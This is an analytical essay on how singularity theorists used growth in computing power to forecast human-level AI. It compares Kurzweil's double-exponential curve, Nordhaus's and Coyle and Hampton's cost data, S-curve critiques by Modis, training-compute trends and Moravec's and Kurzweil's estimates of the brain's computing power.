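# Computing Power Growth as a Driver of Social Change in Singularity Theories

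## The argument in outline: from faster computers to a transformed society

The technological singularity is a hypothetical break in human history caused by advances in technology. Some writers use the word for a long acceleration of technical progress, others for the sudden appearance of machines far more intelligent than people. Many of them start from the observation that computers have become faster and cheaper at a steady pace for decades. They argue that this trend would lead to machines with human-level ability, which would then transform the economy and society.

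The reasoning has five links:

1. Computing power, the number of elementary calculations a machine can do per second, grows exponentially. The usual evidence is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.
2. Enough computing power yields machines that match or exceed human ability.
3. Such machines speed up further progress, including progress in building machines.
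4. Faster progress changes the economy and society.
5. Because the growth is regular, a forecaster can read the date of the change off the curve.

Six writers supplied most of this argument. The British mathematician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), argued that a machine better than any person at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and would set off an "intelligence explosion". Ray Solomonoff, an American who pioneered the mathematics of learning from data, modelled this kind of feedback with equations in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated when computer hardware would match the human brain. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the word "singularity" its present use in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). The inventor Ray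 Kurzweil, in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), extended the trend in computing to a general law that each stage of technology supplies the tools for the next, so progress keeps speeding up. The economist Robin Hanson applied standard growth models to an economy in which machines can replace human workers.

Few writers accept all five links in the same form. Good's central argument begins once the machine exists, so it does not depend on a growth curve. Hanson's model of an economy with machine intelligence leaves out the feedback. Sandberg notes in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, a review of the quantitative models, that Hanson does not assume that a faster-growing economy speeds up technology, but still finds growth at least ten times as fast as today's. The philosopher Max More, who debated the subject with Kurzweil in *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity*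 (2002), expected a transformation but thought the uncertainties were too great to predict a single date.

The links can also fail separately, and Vinge described one such case. At a workshop in 1992, a minority of the participants suspected that single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed. If so, the computers of the day were as much as ten orders of magnitude (a factor of ten billion) short of the brain. Vinge wrote that engineers would then at some point become unable to manage the complexity of their own designs, and hardware performance would level off. The world would have very powerful computers, none of them intelligent, in what would look like a golden age but would also be the end of progress. The links are not wholly independent, however, because in this scenario the lack of intelligent machines to design hardware eventually stops the growth of computing power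 too.

The rest of the argument could still hold if computing power did not grow exponentially. Sandberg formalises a sketch by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in which machine intelligence rises linearly from a very low level. Observers notice little while machines are far less intelligent than people, then see them pass through the narrow range of human intelligence and exceed it. Slower growth in computing would invalidate a predicted date calculated from the exponential curve, but machines could still surpass people.

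### Where the word comes from and what it means

The earliest known use of "singularity" in this sense is in an obituary, *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about how technology and people's way of life were changing faster and faster. The trend seemed to lead to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in its familiar form. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function has no limit, finite or infinite. Ulam did not explain whether he and von Neumann had that technical sense in mind, or which words were von Neumann's.

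The passage does not mention intelligent machines, and Vinge observed that von Neumann still seemed to be thinking of normal progress. Vinge considered the creation of superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity. Without it, he wrote, the world would get only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He chose the word "singularity" because he thought our models of the world would stop working once such intelligence existed.

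Later writers stretched it further. Sandberg counts nine meanings in the literature:

- accelerating change
- technology that improves itself
- an intelligence explosion
- the emergence of superintelligence
- a horizon beyond which prediction fails
- a transition to a new form of organisation
- a crisis that growing complexity brings on
- the point at which growth stops accelerating and begins to slow
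- infinite progress in a finite time, which few if any authors think plausible

He finds three main groups among them: accelerating change, an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence, and a limit to prediction. More had made a similar division. His first singularity was a "wall", or prediction horizon, and his second was an AI singularity, which he associated with Moravec and in which machines leave people behind. The third, which he expected, was a "surge", a historically brief transition to a posthuman condition, with the rate of change staying finite throughout.

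These meanings require different evidence. A long record of growth can count for or against accelerating change, but it has little bearing on an intelligence explosion or a limit to prediction, as Sandberg notes, because neither has to arise from a process already under way. Treating the terms as equivalent obscures this distinction. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), for instance, use "intelligence explosion" and "technological singularity" as two names for one chain of events, in which human-level AI leads fairly rapidly to systems far beyond it.

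The meanings also conflict. Kurzweil's curve of computing power continues smoothly for decades after the date at which he expects machines to think as well as people. Good's view implies that the curve should bend sharply upward when such machines arrive, while on Vinge's, nobody today can say much about what follows.

Kurzweil answered the problem of prediction by arguing that people will merge with their technology, so someone will always be able to follow the changes, even if that someone is a superintelligence. Max More similarly argued that the horizon of prediction may lie fewer years ahead as progress accelerates, but that it also moves forward as we do. On this view, the limit depends on the observer's abilities and need not fall on a particular date.

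### Very fast growth and infinite growth

Whether a quantity would become infinite in a finite time or just keep growing depends on the type of growth. In exponential growth, a quantity increases in proportion to its size, so its doubling time stays fixed. This is common and unremarkable in itself. The computer scientist Ed Felten, in Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, gives the example of a bank account at 1 per cent interest, which doubles about every 70 years. In double exponential growth, the growth rate itself rises exponentially, so the doubling time keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time shrinks so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period.

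The table shows three quantities that all start at 1 and reach 2 after ten years. The exponential quantity doubles every ten years. The double exponential quantity doubles once in the first decade, twice in the second, four times in the third, and so on. Each doubling of the hyperbolic quantity takes half as long as the one before. The first takes ten years, the second five, and the third two and a half, and the whole infinite series of doublings takes twenty years.

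| Years elapsed | Exponential | Double exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 19 | 3.7 | 6.6 | 20 |
| 20 | 4 | 8 | infinite |
| 40 | 16 | 32,768 | no meaningful value |
| 100 | 1,024 | about 9 × 10³⁰⁷ | no meaningful value |

By year 100 the double exponential quantity is still finite, but it is far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is roughly 10⁸⁰. The hyperbolic formula stops making sense at year 20. In practice both formulas must fail at some point, since even a finite quantity can be too large to be possible.

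Most modelers do not take the infinities in their growth models literally. Solomonoff, whose equations reach infinity, wrote that infinities in science usually show that the equations are breaking down. Sandberg compares them to those in Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity, which mark the limits of those theories without making them useless elsewhere. An infinity in a growth model probably means that some factor outside the model will take over before the predicted date.

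In the exchange with More, Kurzweil showed how small a change in assumptions separates the two cases. He used two variables: V, the computing power that a given sum buys, and W, the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Suppose that V is proportional to W, and that knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to V. Then W grows in proportion to itself, which is ordinary exponential growth. Kurzweil next added spending on computers, which he took to rise exponentially on its own. More machines now produce knowledge each year, the growth rate climbs along with the spending, and the result is double exponential. (The formula he printed for this case is actually slower, since it reduces to an exponential of time squared, whose growth rate rises only in a straight line. His equations, solved in full, do give a double exponential.)

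Moravec thought this too cautious because independent inventions multiply each other's effects. For example, an algorithm that halves the work and a circuit that doubles the speed together give a fourfold gain. Computing power should then rise exponentially with knowledge, so that V = eᵂ. If knowledge in turn accumulates at the rate V, the solution is V = −1/t, where time t runs from negative values up to zero. This is hyperbolic growth, which becomes infinite at t = 0. Moravec and Kurzweil agreed that Moravec's assumption was too optimistic, since new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, and that Kurzweil's was too pessimistic. Kurzweil then found that his own model also becomes infinite if spending rises in step with knowledge. He preferred the finite version because he found infinite change hard to imagine, which is a reasonable instinct but isn't evidence about spending. Sandberg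 objects that it is unclear why spending should not depend on the growth of knowledge.

Sandberg discusses a general equation that makes the threshold explicit. In it, a quantity X grows at the rate gX^φ, where g is a constant and the exponent φ (phi) measures how strongly past growth helps further growth. If φ equals 1, growth is exponential. If φ is even slightly above 1, X becomes infinite at a finite date. That date depends heavily on the exponent, so a modeller who establishes only that growth is "faster than exponential" has learned very little about timing. If X starts at 1 and initially grows by 7 per cent a year, it becomes infinite after about 14 years when φ is 2, about 143 years when φ is 1.1, and more than 1,400 years when φ is 1.01.

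Felten, who calls himself a singularity sceptic, sees no theoretical reason to expect a literal infinity and adds that virtually nothing in nature or human affairs grows faster than exponentially. The AI researcher Paul Christiano disputed the second claim in a comment on the article. He pointed out that world population once grew by about 0.001 per cent a year, later by 0.01, then 0.1, then 1 per cent. He accepted that growth rates cannot rise forever, but asked whether there is still room for growth of 10 or 100 per cent a year, which most people would call a singularity. His example counters Felten's generalisation about the past and rightly shifts the dispute to finite growth rates.

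More told Kurzweil that a double exponential might describe the invention of technologies but not their adoption. Businesses had used computers for decades before the effect on productivity became evident in the mid-1990s, and many companies were buying good software but failing to reorganise their work around it. Kurzweil replied that two world wars and the Great Depression had barely affected the underlying trends, and that new technologies were reaching a quarter of the American population in less and less time. This only partly answers More's objection, since people can buy a device long before their employers learn to work differently. But More had no model of slow adoption either, and guessed that it might delay change by two years or by twenty.

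### The two uses of statistical modelling

Statistics enters the argument in two places. One is the fitting of curves to past growth. Kurzweil collected figures for twentieth-century calculating machines and computers and fitted a formula for the calculations per second that 1,000 dollars buys:

log₁₀(calculations per second) = 6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00

This is a true double exponential. Anyone can put a future year into it and get a number, which is how the curve yields dates. The number is reliable only if whatever produced the past growth continues. Solomonoff acknowledged that once the technologies already in sight run out, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past."

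Forecasts from fitted curves have failed before. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to world population that reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, the "doomsday" of their paper's title. Population departed from the curve after about 1970. Sandberg also describes how Theodore Modis and Kurzweil drew opposite conclusions from the same data. Modis, a forecaster, compiled a list of evolutionary turning points and found that an S-shaped curve fitted best, with the present about halfway along. Kurzweil plotted the same events and concluded that the rate of major shifts doubles every decade. Lists like this are easy to bias, because recent events are better documented and seem more dramatic, and because people who expect a singularity are more likely to try curves that contain one. Data on calculations per dollar are much more reliable, but forecasters still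 have to choose which curve to fit.

Statistics is also used inside the machines. In statistical learning, a program adjusts the numerical parameters of a model until the model's outputs fit a set of examples, so nobody has to write the rules by hand. More computing power allows larger models and more examples. Solomonoff thought a computer would have to learn in order to understand English, because the meaning of a phrase changes with context in more ways than a programmer could list. He also expected that training the first very intelligent machine would be expensive but training the next would cost very little, because the owners could copy the memory of the first.

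Solomonoff had been working towards this since at least 1960, when he introduced algorithmic probability, a method that predicts using every computer program able to reproduce the data so far, with more weight given to shorter programs. Grace Solomonoff (2026) writes in *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability* that he championed probability in AI through decades when it was unpopular.

The two uses support different links in the argument. Curve fitting bears on how fast computing power grows and on the date, while learning bears on whether computing power becomes ability. Vinge mostly skipped that second step in 1993. He based his forecast largely on the hardware trend, though he expected the software to be "a tricky process, involving lots of false starts". A forecaster could correctly predict the price of a calculation for fifty years and still be wrong about what the machines can do.

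## How fast computing power has grown, and whether the curve can be extended

Moore's law, the usual evidence for exponential growth in computing, began as an observation about manufacturing costs. An integrated circuit is a set of transistors and other components on one piece of silicon. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, explained that adding components to a circuit lowers the cost of each one, because they share the same silicon and package. Past a certain number, though, defects spoil so many circuits that the cost per component rises again. The number of components that minimized this cost was about 50 in 1965 and had been doubling roughly every year. Moore saw no reason for the doubling to stop within ten years, which would bring the number to 65,000 by 1975.

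Circuit complexity doubled about every year, and Moore (1975) examined the sources of this growth in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*. He compared the first planar transistor of 1959 with a 1975 memory chip that was about 65,000 times as complex. Chips had grown about 20 times larger in area, and finer lines packed components about 32 times more densely, which together account for a factor of 640. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what he called "device and circuit cleverness", meaning designs that wasted less of the surface on insulation and wiring. Moore expected chips to keep growing and lines to keep shrinking, but little wasted surface was left to recover, and he thought cleverness could contribute at most another factor of four. He therefore predicted that the doubling time would lengthen from one year to about two by the end of the decade. The Computer History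 Museum adds that his newer data included more microprocessors, which were somewhat less dense than memory chips.

Transistor count, computer speed and the cost of a calculation are different measures, but for decades all three improved together because smaller transistors also switch faster. Kurzweil reasoned that twice as many transistors, each running twice as fast, would quadruple computing power every two years. The gains in speed depended on keeping the chips cool. Moore had pointed out in 1965 that smaller components could run faster on the same power per unit of area, but this relation, now called Dennard scaling, broke down around 2004. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) describes how clock speeds (the steps a processor takes per second) stalled soon afterwards. Manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors, or cores, on each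 chip, which helps only with work that a program can divide among them.

Computer performance has at times grown faster than Moore's law and at times more slowly. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, found that from 1982 to 2001 performance grew 18 per cent a year faster than Moore's law would indicate. Coyle and Hampton found that it has grown more slowly than Moore's law since about 2000. So even if transistor counts are still doubling, computers may not be getting faster or cheaper at the same rate.

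### Kurzweil's curve and its formula

The singularity argument depends on price-performance, the computing power that a given sum buys, and on a record that begins before the integrated circuit. Kurzweil plotted the speed per 1,000 inflation-adjusted dollars of 49 well-known calculators and computers from the twentieth century. He estimated that this figure doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001.

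Kurzweil divided this history into five hardware "paradigms": electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and integrated circuits. Growth within each paradigm follows an S-curve. It starts slowly, speeds up, and flattens as engineers exhaust the method. They then turn to another, and the successive S-curves join into one rising line. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019, as transistors approached the size of a few atoms, and expected three-dimensional circuits to become the next paradigm.

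Kurzweil fitted a double exponential to these machines. It puts the number of calculations per second that 1,000 dollars buys at 10^(6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^t − 11.00), where t is the number of centuries since 1900. For 2000, t is 1 and the outer exponent is 9.4, which gives about 2.5 billion. For 2023, t is 1.23 and the outer exponent is about 16.03, which gives about 1.1 × 10¹⁶. The formula thus implies a more than four-millionfold improvement in 23 years. Its doubling time falls from about four years in 1900 to 1.2 years in 2000 and eleven months in 2023.

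Market prices can serve as a rough check. HumanProgress's *vastly cheaper computation* puts the price of a billion floating-point operations per second at $18.7 million in 1984, $640 in 2000 and 3 cents in late 2017. A comparison for 2023 is Nvidia's GeForce RTX 4090 graphics card, which went on sale in October 2022 for $1,599. Nvidia rates it at about 83 trillion operations per second at single precision (32 bits per number).

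| Year | Kurzweil's formula, per 1,000 dollars | From market prices, per 1,000 dollars | Formula divided by market figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 5.9 × 10⁵ | 5.3 × 10⁴ | 11 |
| 2000 | 2.5 × 10⁹ | 1.6 × 10⁹ | 1.6 |
| 2017 | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | 3.3 × 10¹³ | 4 |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 5.2 × 10¹³ | about 200 |

These ratios are approximate. Correcting the prices for inflation would change them by less than a factor of two. HumanProgress also doesn't state the numerical precision its figures assume, which matters because many chips run several times faster on shorter numbers. Nvidia's card has units that are two to four times as fast with 16-bit numbers, and using those speeds would reduce the 2023 gap to a factor of between 50 and 100.

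Kurzweil has a partial defence, because he noted that his figures from 2000 onward assume the simple calculations of a neural network, which he thought would be at least 100 times cheaper than those of an ordinary processor. On that assumption, his forecast for 2023 amounts to about 10¹⁴ conventional calculations per second, only twice what the graphics card delivers. But he fitted the formula to twentieth-century machines doing conventional arithmetic, and the curve has no step at 2000 to reflect the change of unit, which makes the forecast a hundred times easier to meet. The change also affects his prediction that 1,000 dollars would buy the computing power of a human brain, as he estimated it, in 2023.

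### Nordhaus's record of computing costs

Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, assembled a much larger set of 253 devices. He gave hand calculation a value of one, roughly the speed of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80. He rated the earliest machines by how long they took to add two numbers, mid-century computers by formulas that combine the speed of arithmetic with features such as memory, and recent computers by standard test programs. His costs cover both buying and running a machine, including interest, depreciation and estimated operating expenses.

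Linking such different tests over 150 years could introduce a large error, so Nordhaus checked the result directly. A colleague ran 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions on an ordinary personal computer. The machine was 470 billion times as fast as a person, compared with 410 billion in the linked index. Absolute levels still need to be treated with care, because the scale on a graph in Nordhaus's 2001 draft differs from other sources by about seven orders of magnitude and appears to be mislabelled, as AI Impacts points out in *Trends in the cost of computing*. Mislabelling would not affect the growth rates.

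The cost of a computation fell by a factor of about seven trillion between hand calculation and the computers of 2006, so Kurzweil was right that the growth in computing power extends far beyond the integrated circuit.

The two histories differ in shape, however. Nordhaus found gains of only about 3 per cent a year before the 1940s, which was probably close to the average for the whole economy. The best machines before the Second World War were 10 to 100 times as fast as hand calculation. As late as 1946, a Japanese abacus champion beat the US Army's best electric calculator operator in a Tokyo contest, adding 50 numbers in an average of 75 seconds, compared with his opponent's 120. Using a statistical test, Nordhaus dated the break in the trend to about 1944. From 1945 to 1980 the cost of a computation halved about every 1.9 years, and after 1980 about every 1.1 years.

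In Kurzweil's formula, price-performance rises about 6,000-fold between 1900 and 1940. In Nordhaus's data, the typical cost of a computation fell less than sixfold between the late nineteenth century and the 1940s. Some of this gap may come from the different treatment of operating costs, and some from Kurzweil's choice of famous machines, since machines often become famous by being ahead of their time. The early data are also weak. Nordhaus considered only 12 of his 32 technologies from before 1940 reasonably reliable, and he warns that estimates for the same machine can differ by a factor of three, though errors of that size cannot explain a thousandfold difference.

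The disagreement matters for the forecast because the early machines help give Kurzweil's curve its upward bend. If progress was slow until electronics arrived and fast afterward, the record contains one large jump followed by uneven growth, which is weaker grounds for expecting the doubling time to keep shrinking. Nordhaus did find a second acceleration around 1985, so the post-war record isn't a plain exponential either.

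### The slowdown since 2005

Coyle and Hampton, economists at Cambridge, extended this kind of measurement to 2022. They matched the prices of central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips in most computers, with their scores on four standard tests. For graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out many calculations in parallel, they used price and performance data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Chipmakers designed GPUs for video, but AI developers have increasingly used them for machine learning since about 2010.

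Their tables give growth rates as base-10 logarithms, so a printed "19.5 per cent" for CPUs in 2000–2005 means that the cost of a calculation fell by about 36 per cent a year. Nordhaus's rates are natural logarithms. The table below converts both sets of rates into doubling times.

| Period | Machines | Source | Years for calculations per dollar to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1955 | All computers | Nordhaus | 1.5 |
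| 1955–1965 | All computers | Nordhaus | 1.6 |
| 1965–1975 | All computers | Nordhaus | 1.9 |
| 1975–1985 | All computers | Nordhaus | 3.2 |
| 1985–1995 | All computers | Nordhaus | 0.9 |
| 1995–2006 | All computers | Nordhaus | 1.1 |
| 2000–2005 | CPUs | Coyle and Hampton | 1.5 |
| 2005–2015 | CPUs | Coyle and Hampton | 3.4 |
| 2015–2022 | CPUs | Coyle and Hampton | 21 |
| 2006–2015 | GPUs | Coyle and Hampton | 2.1 |
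| 2015–2022 | GPUs | Coyle and Hampton | 3.7 |

The figure of 21 years exaggerates how poorly CPUs did. It averages four tests, including one on which the cost of computing rose after 2015. That test measures how quickly a chip finishes a single task with decimal numbers. On the two tests of total work done, which reflect the benefit of extra cores, calculations per dollar doubled every six or seven years. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand from AI and other heavy users may have pushed up prices, as did the chip shortages of the pandemic, although the slowdown began earlier.

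Even the GPUs fell well short of the formula, which implies a doubling time of slightly less than a year for 2015–2022. Growth slowed, although Kurzweil had forecast that it would accelerate. Price-performance was still growing exponentially, and 3.7 years is a short doubling time by the standards of most industries.

### Whether paradigms keep replacing one another

Kurzweil could answer that GPUs are the kind of replacement he had in mind, since they took over much of the heaviest work as the CPU approached its limits. But GPUs are also integrated circuits, built from the same sort of transistors, so they belong to the fifth paradigm on his own list. Whether they count as a sixth depends on how broadly one defines a paradigm, which he left open. Nordhaus divided the same history into seven stages, beginning with hand calculation, and his dates overlap. The relay machines in his data run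 only from 1939 to 1944, and vacuum tubes had appeared by 1942.

With a loose enough definition, a forecaster can find a new paradigm wherever growth continued. A stricter test is whether growth keeps its pace while one technology replaces another, and the record on that test is mixed. The doubling time rose to 3.2 years in 1975–1985 and then fell below one year in the following decade, as one would expect after a pause if Kurzweil is right. Nordhaus could not establish what caused the slowdown. The move to GPUs after 2005 has not yet had a comparable effect. Kurzweil counts four complete transitions, which are too few to show that a fifth must come on time.

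The choice of machines also affects the recent trend. Coyle and Hampton had no data on how much computing people do on each type of chip, so they tried several assumptions about the GPU share. In one, GPUs supplied 1 per cent of computing in 2006 and only 5 per cent by 2022, and the average cost of a calculation fell by about 4 per cent a year after 2015. In another, the GPU share reached 50 per cent and the cost fell by about 17 per cent a year. A curve that follows the best chip for AI will therefore be much steeper than one that follows computing as a whole. The steeper curve is reasonable for a forecast about AI, but not for predicting the cost of other computing, such as running a payroll.

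### S-curves and their ceilings

Theodore Modis, the forecaster who fitted an S-curve to the list of evolutionary turning points, made the best-known case that such growth must level off. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, used the simplest S-curve, the logistic:

X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀)))

Here M is the ceiling, t₀ is the time at which growth is half complete, and α sets the steepness. Long before t₀ the curve is almost identical to an exponential. When a quantity has reached a fraction p of its ceiling, the matching exponential exceeds it by a fraction p/(1 − p). The gap is about 1 per cent at 1 per cent of the ceiling and 15 per cent at 13 per cent of the ceiling. Halfway up, the exponential is twice as high as the S-curve. Modis thought a gap of 15 per cent was too large to overlook. By that standard, a trend that still looks exponential must be below about 13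 per cent of its ceiling, which leaves room for at least sevenfold growth.

He also argued that a process below 10 per cent of its final size cannot affect society very seriously, and compared it to a seedling that a rabbit can still eat. In *There Will Be No Singularity* (Modis, 2011), he combined the two limits to argue that any trend that seems about to explode can grow only by another factor of seven to ten, which he considered too little to worry about.

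The lower limit follows from the equation, given Modis's threshold for a visible gap. The upper limit rests on an analogy, and computing is a counterexample. In Nordhaus's data, a calculation in the 1970s cost about four million times as much as one in the early 2000s, yet the computers of the 1970s handled payrolls, airline bookings and space flights. Modis might reply that these machines belonged to an earlier S-curve, but then his limit applies to only one technology at a time, and we can infer little from it about how far computing can go.

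Modis did apply the method to Moore's law. He assumed three more generations of chips, so that transistor counts on Intel's microprocessors would rise by no more than a factor of eight before reaching a ceiling in the late 2020s. Transistor counts on Nvidia's largest graphics chips have already grown by more than that, from 7.1 billion in 2012 to 80 billion in 2022, an elevenfold increase. That is a doubling about every three years, so Modis was right that growth would slow but set the ceiling too low.

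His example of American oil shows why ceilings are hard to see in advance. From 1859 to 1951, an exponential fits cumulative US oil production about as well as an S-curve does. Only then, when production had reached about 20 per cent of its eventual total, did the two curves separate.

*Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* traces the problem to the logistic equation. A quantity X with ceiling M grows at the rate α(1 − X/M), so the ceiling affects growth only through the ratio X/M, which is tiny at first. Suppose X has reached 10. If the ceiling is 1,000, X is growing 1 per cent more slowly than it did at the start; if the ceiling is a million, 0.001 per cent more slowly. Distinguishing these cases would require extremely precise data, but performance estimates for early computers differ by a factor of three. The article recommends asking what produces the growth, because fitting a better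 curve does not solve this problem. Moore did so in 1975 when he split the trend into area, line width and cleverness, and saw that one of the three was nearly used up.

Kurzweil can't establish from a rising curve that the ceiling is far away, nor can Modis establish that it is near. In principle, they agree more than their titles suggest. Modis accepts that one S-curve can follow another, but he expects slow growth in between and a larger S-curve, containing the whole series, that eventually flattens too. Kurzweil accepts that matter and energy set a final limit on computing, but he puts it beyond this century. The lulls in 1975–1985 and after 2015 fit Modis's description, but growth was rapid after 1985, so a lull doesn't necessarily mean that growth is ending for good.

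In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis (2020) pointed out that an exponential trend in change in general implied three "cosmic" milestones by 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none had appeared. This is weaker evidence than a price series, because a different observer might well have counted the smartphone or recent advances in AI as milestones.

Kurzweil also considered the objection that exponential growth always runs out of resources, as rabbits in Australia eventually run out of food. He answered that technology draws on two resources with no close limit, the growing stock of tools from earlier stages and the variety of conditions in which people invent. That may be true of ideas for better computers, but building and running the machines still takes factories, electricity and money, which have become more important as the machines have grown.

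### Cheaper chips and larger budgets

The amount of computation used to train an AI system depends on how much its developers spend on computing and how many calculations each dollar buys. Most singularity writers extrapolated the growth in calculations per dollar, but since about 2010, much of the growth in the largest training runs has come from higher spending.

Epoch AI has estimated the growth of both training compute and spending. Sevilla and Roldán (2024), in *Training compute of frontier AI models grows by 4–5x per year*, estimated that the number of calculations used to train the leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Cottier and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, estimated that the cost of hardware and energy for the most expensive runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year and spending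 2.4-fold, each dollar must buy about 1.9 times as much computation as the year before. Spending therefore accounts for somewhat more than half of the doublings in compute.

That factor of 1.9 is well above the yearly improvement of about 1.2 that Coyle and Hampton found for GPUs after 2015. It is only a rough figure, because the two Epoch studies it is calculated from cover different periods. Part of the remaining difference probably arises because Coyle and Hampton measured GPUs at single precision, whereas developers now commonly train AI models with shorter numbers, which chips process faster. Engineers can go from 32 bits to 16, then to 8 and perhaps to 4, but each halving is available only once and very short numbers eventually become too crude for training, so this gain will run out.

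Spending can't keep growing at this rate for long either. If a training run costs 100 million dollars today and the cost multiplies by 2.4 each year, it would reach over 600 billion dollars after ten years and about 120 trillion after sixteen, more than the present annual output of the world economy. Long before that, spending growth would have to slow to roughly the growth rate of the whole economy. If the price of a calculation kept improving at the GPU rate of 2015–2022, the compute in the largest runs would then double roughly every three or four years, compared with about every half year at present.

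Physical supply may limit growth sooner than money does. Epoch AI concluded in *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024) that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible by 2030. That is about 10,000 times its estimate for GPT-4, the OpenAI model of 2023. Such a run would need several gigawatts of electricity, the output of several large nuclear reactors, and developers might have to spread it over many sites to get enough power. It would also need far more AI chips. Epoch expected the main bottlenecks to be advanced packaging, which joins the parts of a chip together, and high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to the processor. The whole project could cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Power stations and chip factories take years to build, so even a developer with the money might have to wait.

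Miniaturisation has physical limits that don't depend on how much anyone is willing to pay. In 1975 Moore named the charge on the electron and the atomic structure of matter as the fundamental limits on the size of components. Progress towards these limits is permanent, because once engineers know how to make a smaller transistor, every later chip can use it. Training, by contrast, needs new funding for each model. If investors decided that larger models were not worth the cost, the biggest training runs could shrink from one year to the next, even though each calculation would still be as cheap as before.

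## Comparing computers with the human brain

To predict when machines will be able to think, singularity writers needed a target level of computing power as well as the falling price per calculation. Most of them used the human brain as the target. They estimated how many calculations per second a computer would need to match it, then used the growth curve to find when such a computer would become affordable.

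### The brain as a number of calculations

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Neuroscientists understand it unusually well, and robot vision programs do a similar job. Moravec measured computers in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second, and reasoned as follows:

1. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, each of which reports edges or movement in one small patch of the image.
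2. The retina processes about ten such images a second, which makes ten million detections.
3. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so a computer needs a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS, to match the retina.
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching all of it takes about 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

The last step is the weakest because it assumes that all nerve tissue does as much useful computation per unit of volume as the retina. By Moravec's own figures, the brain has only 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina (100 billion versus 100 million), so scaling by neuron count instead of volume would have given one million MIPS, a hundredth of his estimate.

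Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions per position, so it would have to run at about 3 million MIPS to match Deep Blue at chess. That is a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for the brain, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, and one three-thousandth might have seemed just as plausible, so the check could not rule out that his estimate was far too low.

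Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying 10¹¹ neurons by 10³ connections per neuron and by 200 calculations per second at each connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He called this estimate conservatively high. It is 200 times Moravec's figure, largely because they had different ideas of what a computer must reproduce. Moravec had in mind efficient programs that do the same job as groups of about a thousand neurons, and allowed roughly 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron. Kurzweil allowed 200,000 calculations per second for each neuron, enough to handle every connection separately.

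Both writers also had to choose a computer price to turn these estimates into dates. The largest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of Moravec's figure, and he expected their successors to pass it within ten years. But he doubted that anyone would use them to imitate a person, because they cost tens of millions of dollars, scientists needed them for physical simulations, and "millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". He therefore set the threshold at 1,000 dollars, a price at which an artificial brain would cost less than a human worker.

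In 1990 that sum bought 1 MIPS. Reaching 100 million MIPS takes 26.6 doublings, which would be complete in 2017 if each took a year, or in 2030 if each took 18 months. Moravec forecast that this would happen in the 2020s.

Kurzweil derived the dates for the milestones in the table from his double exponential curve, using ten billion brains to represent the human race.

| Computing power | Calculations per second | Price | Year |
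|---|---|---|---|
| One human brain | 2 × 10¹⁶ | A supercomputer | 2010 |
| One human brain | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 1,000 dollars | 2023 |
| One human brain | 2 × 10¹⁶ | One cent | 2037 |
| The human race | 2 × 10²⁶ | 1,000 dollars | 2049 |
| The human race | 2 × 10²⁶ | One cent | 2059 |

He wasn't entirely consistent. Elsewhere in the same essay he expected personal computers to match the brain around 2020.

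### Why hardware seemed to set the pace

These dates matter for AI only if a lack of hardware is holding it back. Moravec argued from the field's history that it was. Between 1960 and 1990 computers became about 100,000 times more powerful, but the typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS, which he rated as barely the power of an insect. Budgets had shrunk, and a growing number of research groups bought cheaper machines. After 1990 the power available to each program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998. Over the same years programs began to recognise continuous speech and steer vehicles across the country.

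Faster machines also changed how the programs worked. At 10 MIPS, programs that read printed text relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters. Above 100 MIPS, they could learn unusual typefaces from examples. Moravec's account explains thirty disappointing years without supposing that AI researchers had the wrong ideas. But researchers also had those thirty years to improve their methods, and his history can't separate the effect of better methods from that of faster machines.

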